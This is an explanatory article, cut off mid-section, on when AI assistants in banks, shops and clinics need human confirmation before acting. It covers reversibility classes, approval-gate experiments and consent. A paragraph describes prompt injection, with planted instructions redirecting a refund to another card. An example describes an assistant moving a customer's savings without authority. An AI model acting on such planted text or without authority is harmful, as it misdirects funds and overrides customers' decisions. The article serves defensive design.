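# Actions an AI assistant should not take without confirmation in banking, retail and healthcare

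## How an AI assistant changes an account, an order or a patient record

An AI assistant is a language-model system that can call software tools for a customer or an employee. A language model alone only produces text, and a person decides what to do next. Once engineers connect the model to the software of a bank, a shop or a clinic, it can freeze a card, refund a parcel or send a prescription to a pharmacy. Many companies call such a system an agent. The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’*, drawing on IBM and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank and financial regulator), distinguishes generative AI, which typically leaves the decision and the next step to a human, from agentic AI, which selects tools and starts actions without continuous human direction.

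The difference between answering a question and taking an action matters most when the assistant makes a mistake. A customer can question a wrong answer about a refund before acting on it, but once the assistant issues a wrong refund, the money has already moved. Institutions that deploy assistants therefore have to decide which actions need confirmation. Confirmation means that someone with the authority to approve an action is told exactly what it is and specifically agrees to it before the assistant carries it out.

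### From a sentence to a changed record

Suppose a bank customer asks an AI assistant to raise their card limit to £3,000. The model has no direct access to the bank's database. To change the limit, it must output a tool call, a structured request to another system that names an operation and the values to use, such as "set card limit, account 123, 3,000 pounds". Software around the model passes the call to the banking system and returns the result to the model as text.

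*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) describes the assistant's interaction with the user and the database as a loop. At each turn the assistant takes one of four kinds of action: it asks the user something, searches for information, calls a function, or reasons without any outside effect. It then receives an observation from the user or the database. The assistant draws action A_i from a probability distribution P(A_i | E_{i−1}, O_{i−1}), where O_{i−1} is the latest observation and E_{i−1} is the current state, made up of the conversation log and the contents of the database. A fixed rule h then produces the new state, E_i = h(E_{i−1}, O_{i−1}, A_i). The choice of action is therefore probabilistic, and the resulting change to the database is deterministic. The assistant sees the whole log but sees the database only through its own tool calls, so a fact that nobody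 mentioned and no call retrieved does not affect its choice.

To change the card limit, the assistant would start with read actions, which only retrieve information: the type of card, the current limit and the payment history. The last call would be a write action, which changes a record, moves value or sends something, such as "set credit limit, card ending 4417, 3,000 pounds". The banking system would execute it, the record would show the new limit, and the assistant would tell the customer. This example is invented. Capital One, a large American card issuer, deliberately limits its Chat Concierge assistant to low-stakes actions such as booking appointments and is in no hurry to use agents for credit decisions, according to Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One’s AI stairway to heaven*.

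Some assistants are built to complete a refund themselves. DeepL, a translation company that also sells a customer-service agent, describes the agent reading the customer's ticket, verifying the account and subscription, checking the request against the refund policy, issuing the refund and writing to the customer. Gorgias' *Resolve return and refund requests in seconds* describes a clothing brand's assistant handling a partial refund for a shopper who paid by two methods. The assistant finds the returned order, recognises the split payment and sends each portion back to the method it came from. Both companies sell the software they describe, and their accounts cover what it is designed to do but give no error rate.

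The most detailed public account of this process comes from medicine, because Utah published its contract with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient seeking a renewal first opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. The patient then photographs the old label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software extracts the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to the verified identity. If it cannot, the request stops. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between American prescribers and pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

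The system starts the medical questions only after this. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs and supplements, allergies, recent illness, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If renewal looks appropriate, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. During an initial period, a physician reviews the prescription before it is sent. Nearly every step in this procedure is a read action or a question, and the one write action that matters medically is sending the prescription at the end.

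### Why the receiving system accepts a wrong call

Every call carries a credential, a digital key that identifies the caller. The receiving system checks the key and looks up its permissions, which determine what the caller may read and write. Designers can tie an assistant to the permissions of the customer who is logged in. According to Revolut's *Ask, and AIR makes it happen* (2026), the bank's assistant, AIR, can read only data that the customer can already see. Designers can also give an assistant a service account with rights over many customers' records, which is convenient for a call centre but far more dangerous if something misdirects the assistant.

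After checking the credential, the receiving system usually checks whether the request is valid. For a refund, it checks that the order exists and that the amount is a number no larger than what the shopper paid. If the request passes, the system runs it. None of these checks compares the request with what the customer meant. If the shopper wanted to return order 132 and the assistant requests a refund on order 123, every field is still valid, and the refund leaves the same kind of log entry as a correct one.

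Some institutions want another check between an assistant's proposed action and its execution. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore unveiled an industry white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to The Business Times' summary, a checkpoint verifies whether the agent is registered, finds the controls that apply to the proposed action, decides how to handle it, and always records the basis and outcome. This could stop a payment above a cap or send it to an employee for handling. It would be less effective against a modest payment to the wrong person, since that breaks no rule.

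### Where wrong calls come from

The most obvious way an assistant makes a wrong change is by misreading the request. "Put my card limit up" can mean the spending limit, which customers set on their own card to control their spending, or the credit limit, which is the amount the bank decides to lend. Revolut's assistant manages spending limits. An assistant that can change both has to pick one or ask, and Oh and colleagues list acting before an ambiguity is resolved among the characteristic failures of agents.

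Oh and colleagues tested how well a model's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged a score of 0.509 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.447, where 1 is success and 0 is failure. Stated confidence was then rated on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.575 on retail and 0.685 on telecom, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.523 on retail. Both models have since had successors, and success rates vary greatly by task (Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.965 on telecom), so these scores are weak evidence of how today's assistants perform. But they do count against designing an assistant to ask a person only when it reports being unsure.

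Missing facts cause errors even when the assistant has understood the request. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and compared that ideal with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew. The comparison is fair because, as Doctronic's proposal notes, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. A person who confirms a renewal with only the information the assistant had will miss the same things.

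An assistant can invent a policy and so get the institution's own rules wrong. A language model produces likely text, and a likely-sounding returns policy may differ from the real one. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the assistant assumes 60 without looking up the rule. It then tells the shopper that the return qualifies and issues the refund, and each step is consistent with the last. The policy check in DeepL's sequence is meant to prevent this, but it has to retrieve the actual policy rather than rely on the model to recall it.

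Unlike the errors above, prompt injection is deliberate. Someone plants text in material the assistant reads to make it act against its user or operator. This can work because the operator's instructions, the customer's messages and the contents of an email or web page all reach the model as text, and the model may follow a command in the wrong part of it. A note attached to a return might contain an instruction to send the refund to a different card. At a pharmacy, a doctored photograph of a label could contain a similar instruction. The resulting call has a valid credential and correct fields, so the receiving system has no reason to refuse it.

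In its status report on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. It also judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and reported hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then. These findings are much more reassuring about ordinary patients than about attackers.

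### Whose assistant it is

Revolut runs its own assistant, AIR. The bank chooses the model, writes its instructions, decides which tools it can call and can log every step. A bank can also buy an assistant from a company such as Visa, which offers a conversational one that works inside banks' existing apps. Visa planned to make it available to American institutions for a pilot in August 2026.

A personal assistant acts for the customer, so if somebody asks ChatGPT to find and pay for a pair of shoes, the shop and the bank receive instructions from software that neither of them configured. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco warns that customers may come to open their AI agent instead of their bank's app. Besides this commercial concern, there is a practical problem. The bank receives a request and a credential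 but may not see the conversation that led to them, so it cannot easily tell whether the assistant followed the customer's instruction, misread it, or acted on one injected by someone else. Banks can limit what outside assistants do, but they will then refuse some requests that their customers really made.

### What "on its own" means, and what assistants do today

AI assistants can have different degrees of autonomy. With the least autonomy, an assistant fills in the refund form or writes the prescription, and an employee carries out the action. With more, the assistant carries out the action itself, but only after a person approves that specific action. With the most, it acts within preset limits, and nobody checks the individual case beforehand. People may still review these cases after the assistant has acted, which can catch a pattern of mistakes and sometimes allows them to repair the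 damage.

Banks' published examples mostly concern the customer's own money and settings. In March 2026 Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, began giving personal customers an assistant that responds to typed requests by setting up savings pots, called "Spaces", and automatic transfers into them. The Next Web (2026) adds that it can guide customers through setting up gambling blocks. One instruction to Starling's assistant can start a series of transfers, though only between the customer's own pots. As of 8 April 2026, Revolut's assistant could freeze a card and manage spending limits, but it needed the customer's biometric approval for sensitive actions, which puts those actions in the middle of the scale. In the United States, J.D. Power found that only 28% of customers of national bank and credit card apps use virtual assistants, and that their satisfaction with them drops sharply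 when they try to dispute a charge or identify fraud.

In retail, vendors advertise full automation. SalesTechStar's *Narvar Introduces NAVI, an Agentic Assistant for Post-Purchase Automation* announced a system designed to resolve returns, refunds and exchanges automatically while protecting the retailer's margin and policy. It was due to be shown for the first time at a New York trade fair in January 2026. Such an announcement is weak evidence of what shops actually permit.

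Utah's medical pilots are designed to reduce physician review in stages. The state announced the Doctronic programme on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Under the contract, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then sample 5–10% a month. After three months, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to sending renewals directly to pharmacies. The pilot still excludes new prescriptions,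 dose changes and controlled substances.

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one of them, August AI, which will refill existing prescriptions for stable adults. Prescribers will review each refill before it is issued, and will move to reviewing refills afterwards only in later phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes another, in which Nolla Health's software assesses a face scan and a medical history, chooses among eight acne creams and gels, and sends a new prescription to a pharmacy. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are sent, and then checks at least 10% once a month. At all three stages, each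 prescription carries a clinician's name. In the refill pilots, too, a physician's approval can be a protocol set for the AI in advance, so a pharmacist cannot tell from the name alone whether a physician looked at the case.

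## What makes an operation high-consequence

A high-consequence operation is a write action in which an error would be hard to undo, harm someone who did not choose the action, have legal effect, or be repeated across many people. These operations are the main candidates for confirmation. By contrast, a shopper who asks where a parcel is may trigger a dozen read actions, and approving each one would help nobody. Some actions need confirmation because the decision belongs to somebody else, even if the assistant is certain to get it right.

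### Five criteria

Reversibility describes what can be done after a mistake. An error is reversible if the earlier state can be fully restored, as when an assistant puts a customer's savings into the wrong pot and moves them back an hour later. It is compensable if money or another remedy can repair only part of the harm. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when a patient has swallowed the wrong tablets.

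Who bears the harm matters as well as how large it is. If a shop's assistant refunds an order that nobody returned, the loss falls on the shop, which chose to use the assistant. If the assistant charges the wrong card, the loss falls on a cardholder who may not know the assistant exists. Even when the amounts are equal, a company has much less reason to prevent mistakes that its customers pay for.

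An action has legal effect when it changes what somebody owes or is entitled to, or triggers a legal duty. This can happen even if the record is easy to change. A bank can replace a refusal of credit with an approval the next morning, but by then the refusal may already have required the bank to send a notice giving its reasons.

The number of people affected matters because software repeats mistakes. A wrong price on one order costs a shop the margin on that sale, but a wrong price in the catalogue applies to every order for that product until somebody notices.

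One criterion is authority, meaning whose decision it is, and an action can fail it without harming anyone. Suppose an assistant notices that a customer's money would earn more in another savings account and moves it there. The transfer is reversible, affects one person and leaves them better off, but the customer never agreed to it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats missing authority as enough reason to stop. If an action would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change and nobody has authorised that particular action, the agent should state the consequences and ask for approval.

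The same paper argues that policy should decide in advance which tools count as high-impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can persuade it that a risky action is routine. The criteria are therefore mainly for the people who configure the assistant. A bank can apply them once to the "close account" tool and require approval every time it is used, however a customer or a planted instruction words the request.

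### The argument for asking first

The usual case for confirmation rests on three premises.

1. Assistants make mistakes, or attackers deceive them, often enough to matter.
2. Nobody can repair some of the resulting errors afterwards.
3. A person who sees the action beforehand catches enough errors to justify the cost of asking.

Requiring confirmation makes sense only if assistants make mistakes often enough to matter, institutions cannot repair all of them, and reviewers catch some before approving. If assistants almost never erred, asking would waste time. If institutions could repair every error, it would usually be better to let the assistant act and fix the occasional mistake. If reviewers approved whatever appeared on the screen, confirmation would cause delay without improving safety. Evidence on error rates and reviewers comes from experiments with assistants and the people who check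 them, while evidence on repair comes from records of past mistakes.

The argument does not cover actions that are someone else's to decide. The customer in the savings example should be asked even if the assistant never makes mistakes. Evidence of very low error rates would therefore weaken the case for reviewing refunds, but not the case for asking that customer.

### Can institutions repair the errors?

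Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as an overdose that a patient has already swallowed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often an AI assistant's actions are irreversible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

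This figure probably understates the share in banks, shops and clinics. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Anthropic also could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. Still, if irreversible calls are anywhere near this rare, the premise applies to few actions, and requiring confirmation only for those would cause few interruptions.

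A larger group of errors look repairable in the institution's records but still leave people worse off. The *Consent Order* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, describes one involving ordinary payment software. On 23 April 2021, contractors for the payments company ACI tested its platform with real borrowers' bank details instead of dummy data. The test files entered the payment network as genuine instructions for 1,431,377 debits and 1,444 credits, worth more than $2.3 billion in total, to 478,568 bank accounts.

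ACI sent reversing files the next day, and the corrections settled on the same Monday as the original entries. For most account holders, the reversal came before any money left the account, but some banks had already reduced customers' balances. At one bank, according to the CFPB, about 7,300 account holders saw their available balance fall by more than $10,000 overnight. People could not make purchases, many paid overdraft or insufficient-funds fees, and many spent considerable time demanding corrections. ACI paid a $25 million penalty without admitting or denying the CFPB's findings.

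The prompt reversal prevented most of the damage but came too late for some customers. It also depended on borrowers noticing the error and complaining to their mortgage company, which told ACI. A single wrongly closed account would not produce so many complaints, and its owner might find out only when a salary payment bounced.

Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a tool edit text files, then had a second writer change a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the first edit erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A method that merged the versions preserved that work, but it could not resolve the conflict when both edits touched the same line. Similarly, a bank that restores yesterday's customer record to undo an assistant's mistake could erase a telephone number that the customer corrected this morning.

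Time limits also complicate repair, and *POLAR* (2026), a system for screening service agents' tool calls, includes them in its scoring. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score, while one that a later action can only compensate for loses part of its score in proportion to the loss. If reversal depends on a condition, the call keeps its full score until the condition lapses, then drops to zero. Calls that use something up or have effects outside the system also score zero. An example of a conditional case would be a shop order that the customer can cancel until the warehouse ships it, after which it may not be reversible at all.

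### Twelve classes of action

Banks need a way to record such differences for every assistant they run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated in September, proposes one. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks. A bank would state how much autonomy each deployed agent has, where it operates, what controls contain it, and which of twelve classes of action it may and may not take.

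| Class | Examples | Reversibility in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions, case files, policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile figures | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer-record updates | Reversible |
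| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish something | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, settle a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
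| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Amplifies risk |

Hsu and colleagues say they order the classes of action by reversibility, but the order also reflects consequence. Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer, although it is easier to undo. Delegation comes last because an assistant that can create other agents and give them credentials may gain the ability to take every other class of action. Agents can also do together what none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one retrieves the data, another builds the transaction and a third submits it. The draft therefore requires a bank to classify and test the group as a whole.

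The table covers legal effect less well, mentioning it only for regulatory filings and including no credit decisions among its examples. A refused loan application would most naturally fall under A6, alongside closing a case, and so be treated as office administration. Six modifiers accompany the level of autonomy and fill some of the gaps. They include data sensitivity, customer impact and the range of people affected.

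In Hsu and colleagues' worked example, a bank's agent handles payments that have run into problems. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, and a person approves every material action. Software blocks it from moving funds or contacting anyone outside the bank. This is stricter than asking for confirmation, because approval in the conversation cannot give the agent a tool it lacks. The classification has not been tested in the field, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent.

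### Five classes of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by how someone could recover from them. An R0 action changes nothing outside the assistant, so the assistant may take it freely. The assistant may take an R1 action and then notify the user, provided that recovery meets three conditions. The full earlier state must be on record, the assistant must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log alone does not qualify, because it can show a previous address without enabling the assistant to restore it.

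An R2 action is compensable, meaning a known further step can restore an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state at a bounded cost, as when a shop lets a customer cancel an order for a five-dollar fee. The assistant should ask first or work within a budget approved in advance, which is a form of standing mandate. An R3 action is one where recovery takes a person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit, such as restoring a customer's access to a locked account. The assistant should ask each time. An R4 action is irreversible, and this class includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. The assistant must never take an R4 action unless a person explicitly authorises it. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless trusted information about it supports a lower class.

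To test the scheme, Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. They placed 333 tools in R0, which covers tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, which covers irreversible actions. By their count, more than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8% is not directly comparable because it is a share of calls, and an assistant may call a search tool hundreds of times for each message it sends. The definitions of "irreversible" also differ.

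Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry. Sufi's was higher in 67 cases and lower in six, partly because the two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. This was a weak check, as the paper acknowledges, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The paper warns against reading the result as an accuracy rate, but the disagreement suggests that two institutions could adopt the same five classes and still differ on whether a particular tool needs approval.

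Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to test which actions an approval gate would have stopped. The runs came from two sets of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, which includes prompt injections, and τ²-bench, the customer-service test that Oh and colleagues also used. A planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action. A rule that separates reads from writes would have held 18 of the 29 actions for approval. Their guard, which takes account of what the assistant has already read, would have held all 29.

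Once the assistant has read data, the guard classifies any call that could carry information out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional catches depend on counting web page retrieval as such a call, since the requested address can itself contain stolen data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web retrieval as an ordinary read, the number of catches fell back to 18. The result is a good reason to look closely at supposedly harmless reads, but it is poor evidence that the five classes themselves stop attacks.

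In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run in both cases. Of the 770 such runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the guard. A looser rule that requested approval only for high-severity actions would have made 1,087 requests in total and let 312 of the 770 runs finish without one, but it would have held only nine of the 29 attack actions.

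Nobody was there to answer the requests in the replay, so it could not show whether people would have refused the bad ones. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim to have reduced real harm or to prevent 100% of attacks in general. They also say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity. This matters a good deal in customer service, where a message that gives the wrong delivery hour is irreversible once the customer has read it, but hardly worth an employee's attention.

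### Multiplying the chance of error by its cost

One way to account for severity is to multiply it by the chance of error. For each tool call, *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is r = p × c. If a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of error, with consequences of 0.05 and 0.9, their risks are 0.01 and 0.18. The transfer therefore warrants far more scrutiny, although the assistant is equally unsure of both.

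CASEL then compares the possible responses, such as running the call directly, checking it automatically, trying it in an isolated copy of the system or asking a person to approve it. It chooses the response m with the lowest value of

J(m) = γ_m × r + λ × k(m) + μ × q(m)

where γ_m is the share of errors that remain after the response, k(m) is its computing cost, q(m) is the burden on people, and λ and μ set the weight of these costs. Reversibility limits the choice. CASEL can try out a reversible change in an isolated copy, for instance, but cannot do this with an irreversible commitment.

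Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. With the same amount of computing, 14.75% of task sequences ended with at least one harmful failure under a gate that ranked actions only by the chance of error, compared with 7.02% under CASEL. A simpler gate that ranked actions by p × c did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with CASEL's 8.7%. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from considering consequences at all and from matching the response to how reversible an action is. The full formula mainly reduces the number of actions that need a person's approval.

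These numbers depend on simulated human approval removing 96% of errors, a value that Zhang and colleagues chose and did not measure. When they halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's rate of harmful sequences rose to 21.0%. The probability p is also hard to obtain in practice, since the models' stated confidence poorly distinguished success from failure on Oh and colleagues' retail tasks. CASEL adjusts its estimates against past results, which an institution would first have to collect.

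For the narrower choice between acting and asking a person, a simpler sum will do. Confirmation pays when

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of review

An assistant has to decide whether reducing uncertainty is worth an interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this question to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

Suppose a bank's assistant refunds $20 fees, and 2% of its refunds are wrong, each costing the bank the full $20. If an employee reviewing the refunds would catch 80% of the wrong ones, review saves an average of 0.02 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.32 per refund. If each review takes one minute and the employee earns $30 an hour, it costs $0.50, so the bank does better to let the assistant issue these refunds without confirmation.

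Now suppose the assistant closes accounts and makes fewer mistakes, getting one closure in 200 wrong. A wrong closure costs the customer $2,000 in missed payments, fees and lost time. If review again catches 80% of errors, it saves an average of 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $8 per closure. Even if the employee takes five minutes, at a cost of $2.50, confirmation saves about three times what it costs. The error rate would have to fall below about one in 640 for confirmation to cost more than it saves. These figures are invented, but they show why an assistant may need more supervision for one kind of action than for another, even when it makes fewer mistakes on the first.

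The cost of review should include waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the cost of a question as a fixed fee η plus an amount w for each period of waiting. If the expected wait is 1/a periods, the expected total is η + w/a. Waiting a day to close an account usually does little harm, but waiting ten minutes to freeze a stolen card may cost hundreds of dollars, which is a reason to let the assistant freeze it without asking first.

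Small changes in this cost can reverse the answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does a similar calculation for a robot that has to diagnose a failed grip. If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. These figures include a cost of 3 for the question itself, which puts the break-even accuracy at 59%. If that cost were 1, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy was below 82%, and if it were 10, the robot should never ask.

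### Where the sum fails

The estimated saving from review depends on whose losses it includes. In the account-closure example, the customer loses $2,000, but the bank may lose only $50 of staff time. If the bank counts only its own loss, review saves 0.005 × $50 × 0.8 = $0.20 and no longer appears worthwhile. That conclusion is wrong because it ignores the customer's loss.

Some harms have no adequate price, since no payment can restore the health of a patient harmed by a wrong dose. Health economists put monetary values on injury and death, and a hospital may need these values to decide how many pharmacists to employ, but an average over thousands of patients does not determine what the hospital owed that patient.

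*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that a single fallible check is useful only within a middle range of losses, whereas the sum implies that the case for a check keeps growing with the loss. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being wrong, the reviewer judges correctly 90% of the time, and not acting costs $10. The chance of error is about 1.2% after the reviewer says yes and 50% after a no. If an error costs less than $20, even a no does not justify stopping. If it costs more than about $820, the expected loss exceeds $10 even after a yes, so the assistant should not act, whatever the reviewer answers. Beyond that point, the institution needs a better check, perhaps dual control or a clinician's own examination of the patient, or it should leave the action undone.

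An institution must meet its legal duties even when the error rate is tiny and review costs more than it saves. These duties may include giving notice, giving a reason, or having a qualified person make the decision.

The sum also treats each action as a separate risk. Suppose the assistant issues 10,000 of the 20-dollar refunds. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2%, about 200 refunds are wrong and the bank loses about $4,000. If there is instead a 2% chance that the assistant has misread the refund policy and gets all 10,000 wrong, the expected loss is still $4,000, but the actual loss is either nothing or $200,000.

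For repeated actions, a person should confirm the rule or the batch before it runs. Approving the refunds one by one would cost $5,000 in staff time. Having an employee spend an hour checking how the assistant applies the policy would cost $30 and, with the same 80% chance of catching the error, would save an expected $3,200. CASEL's consequence score only partly accounts for scale. It rises with the number of records affected but is capped at 1, so once it reaches the cap, a tenfold increase in the number of customers doesn't change it.

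### Three hard cases

Deleting a message does not undo what the recipient learned from it. If a bank's assistant tells a customer's husband about an account she had kept private, he will still know about the account after the bank deletes the message. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery to an outsider in R4, whether or not the tool has a delete function. When a notification is incidental, they class the action by the change that triggered the notification. Cancelling a gift order could therefore receive a lower class even if it automatically emails the recipient and spoils the surprise. An institution that uses the scheme should check which of its tools send messages as a side effect.

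A charge can cause harm that a refund does not undo. Suppose a shop's assistant charges a customer $900 twice on a Thursday, the customer's rent payment fails on Friday, and the shop returns the money on Monday. The customer still owes a late fee and has to explain the failed payment to the landlord. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund function alone does not show that the consequences of a charge are bounded, and the ACI case supports their warning. In the shop example, whether a refund could undo the harm depended on the customer's bank balance, which neither the assistant nor an employee approving the charge could see. The customer could have spotted the problem immediately, so customer confirmation is more useful here than staff approval.

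The last case involves a read action, which changes no record. A parent who shares a clinic login with a teenage daughter asks the assistant about upcoming appointments, and the answer mentions a pregnancy test. Hsu and colleagues give reading no reversibility grade in their table, and they explain in a footnote that their scheme leaves out the risk of data leaks and theft. Yet when Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, among the highest scores Anthropic reported.

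The clinic can mostly avoid this difficulty by separating retrieval from display. Looking up the appointment is a read action. Showing the result to someone is a write action because it sends information, and it is irreversible if that person was not entitled to see it. Asking the parent to confirm would be useless, since the parent wants the answer and has no authority to release it. The clinic has to establish who is asking before the assistant displays anything. If it cannot, the daughter or an authorized member of staff has to confirm.

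## What counts as confirmation and who can give it

A person's sincere yes does not always authorise an action. Whether it does depends on what the person saw, when they answered, and whether the decision was theirs to make.

### The parts of a valid yes

A customer asks her bank's assistant to get rid of a savings account she no longer uses. Before the assistant can close it, the bank's app shows her a message: "Close savings account ending 2210 and move £4,180 to current account ending 4417. You will lose your fixed rate of 4.5%, and we cannot reopen this account." The bank closes the account only after she taps "Close account".

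The customer's confirmation is valid because it meets five conditions. The message she answered named the exact action, the amount and the accounts. It also stated the consequence. She owns the account, so she has the authority to close it. She answered before the closure, and her answer applied only to that closure.

If the app had only asked "Shall I go ahead?", she might have thought she was hiding the account from her home screen. If it had left out the fixed rate, she would have known what the bank was about to do but not what it would cost her. The message should also name anyone else the action affects. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) generally lets each owner of a joint account give instructions alone, so she ought to see before she taps that one owner's yes can bind both.

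More detail does not always help the person reviewing a request. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends short, clear requests that state the risk instead of long logs or raw data. But *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) advice to companies that build agents on its cloud, lists showing the reviewer only the proposed action as a mistake. AWS suggests putting the key factors at the top and storing the full background where the reviewer can open it.

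### Logins, terms and silence

A login is not confirmation, though it is easily mistaken for it. A correct password is evidence of who is at the keyboard, but it doesn't show which payment that person wants. A fingerprint used to open the app is also only a login, but a fingerprint given beneath the words "Pay £900 to J. Smith" confirms that payment.

General consent does not count as confirmation because it doesn't specify an action. A customer who accepts 30 pages of terms, or who connects an assistant to her account, has agreed only to certain kinds of action. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* draws the same distinction between giving an agent access and approving everything it then does. An instruction such as "sort out my bills" is more specific, but it still leaves the assistant to choose the payee, the amount and the date. The Swedish outlet Realtid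 quotes Kacy Kim, a marketing professor, as saying that consumers approve goals rather than every click.

An unanswered request does not count as confirmation. IMDA recommends that an agent's action fail by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, and AWS suggests blocking the operation when nobody answers in time. This default is wrong for a few urgent actions, such as freezing a stolen card. For those, the bank should get the customer's permission in advance rather than treat silence as agreement, which would let the assistant take any action it proposed while the customer was asleep.

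Approval for one action does not cover a different one. If a shopper approves a pair of shoes at $40 and the price rises to $65 before checkout, the shopper has not approved the new price. Software can enforce this limit. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, requires users to renew permission to edit files each session. Users can approve some commands permanently for a project, but CodeBuddy can still require fresh approval if a later command fits the permitted pattern but looks suspicious or materially riskier.

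### Four ways to say yes

Customers are the right people to confirm actions involving their own money, orders or care, such as a first payment to a new recipient. They usually know things that nobody at the bank can see, such as which J. Smith they meant to pay. They are poor judges of matters that depend on the institution's rules or on expert knowledge.

Staff approval suits decisions that belong to the institution. If a shopper wants to return a coat a week after the deadline, an employee can weigh the shopper's reasons against the cost to the shop. The employee needs the authority to make that kind of decision for that amount. A new sales assistant who may approve refunds of up to $50 cannot validly approve one of $500, even if the software shows them an "approve" button.

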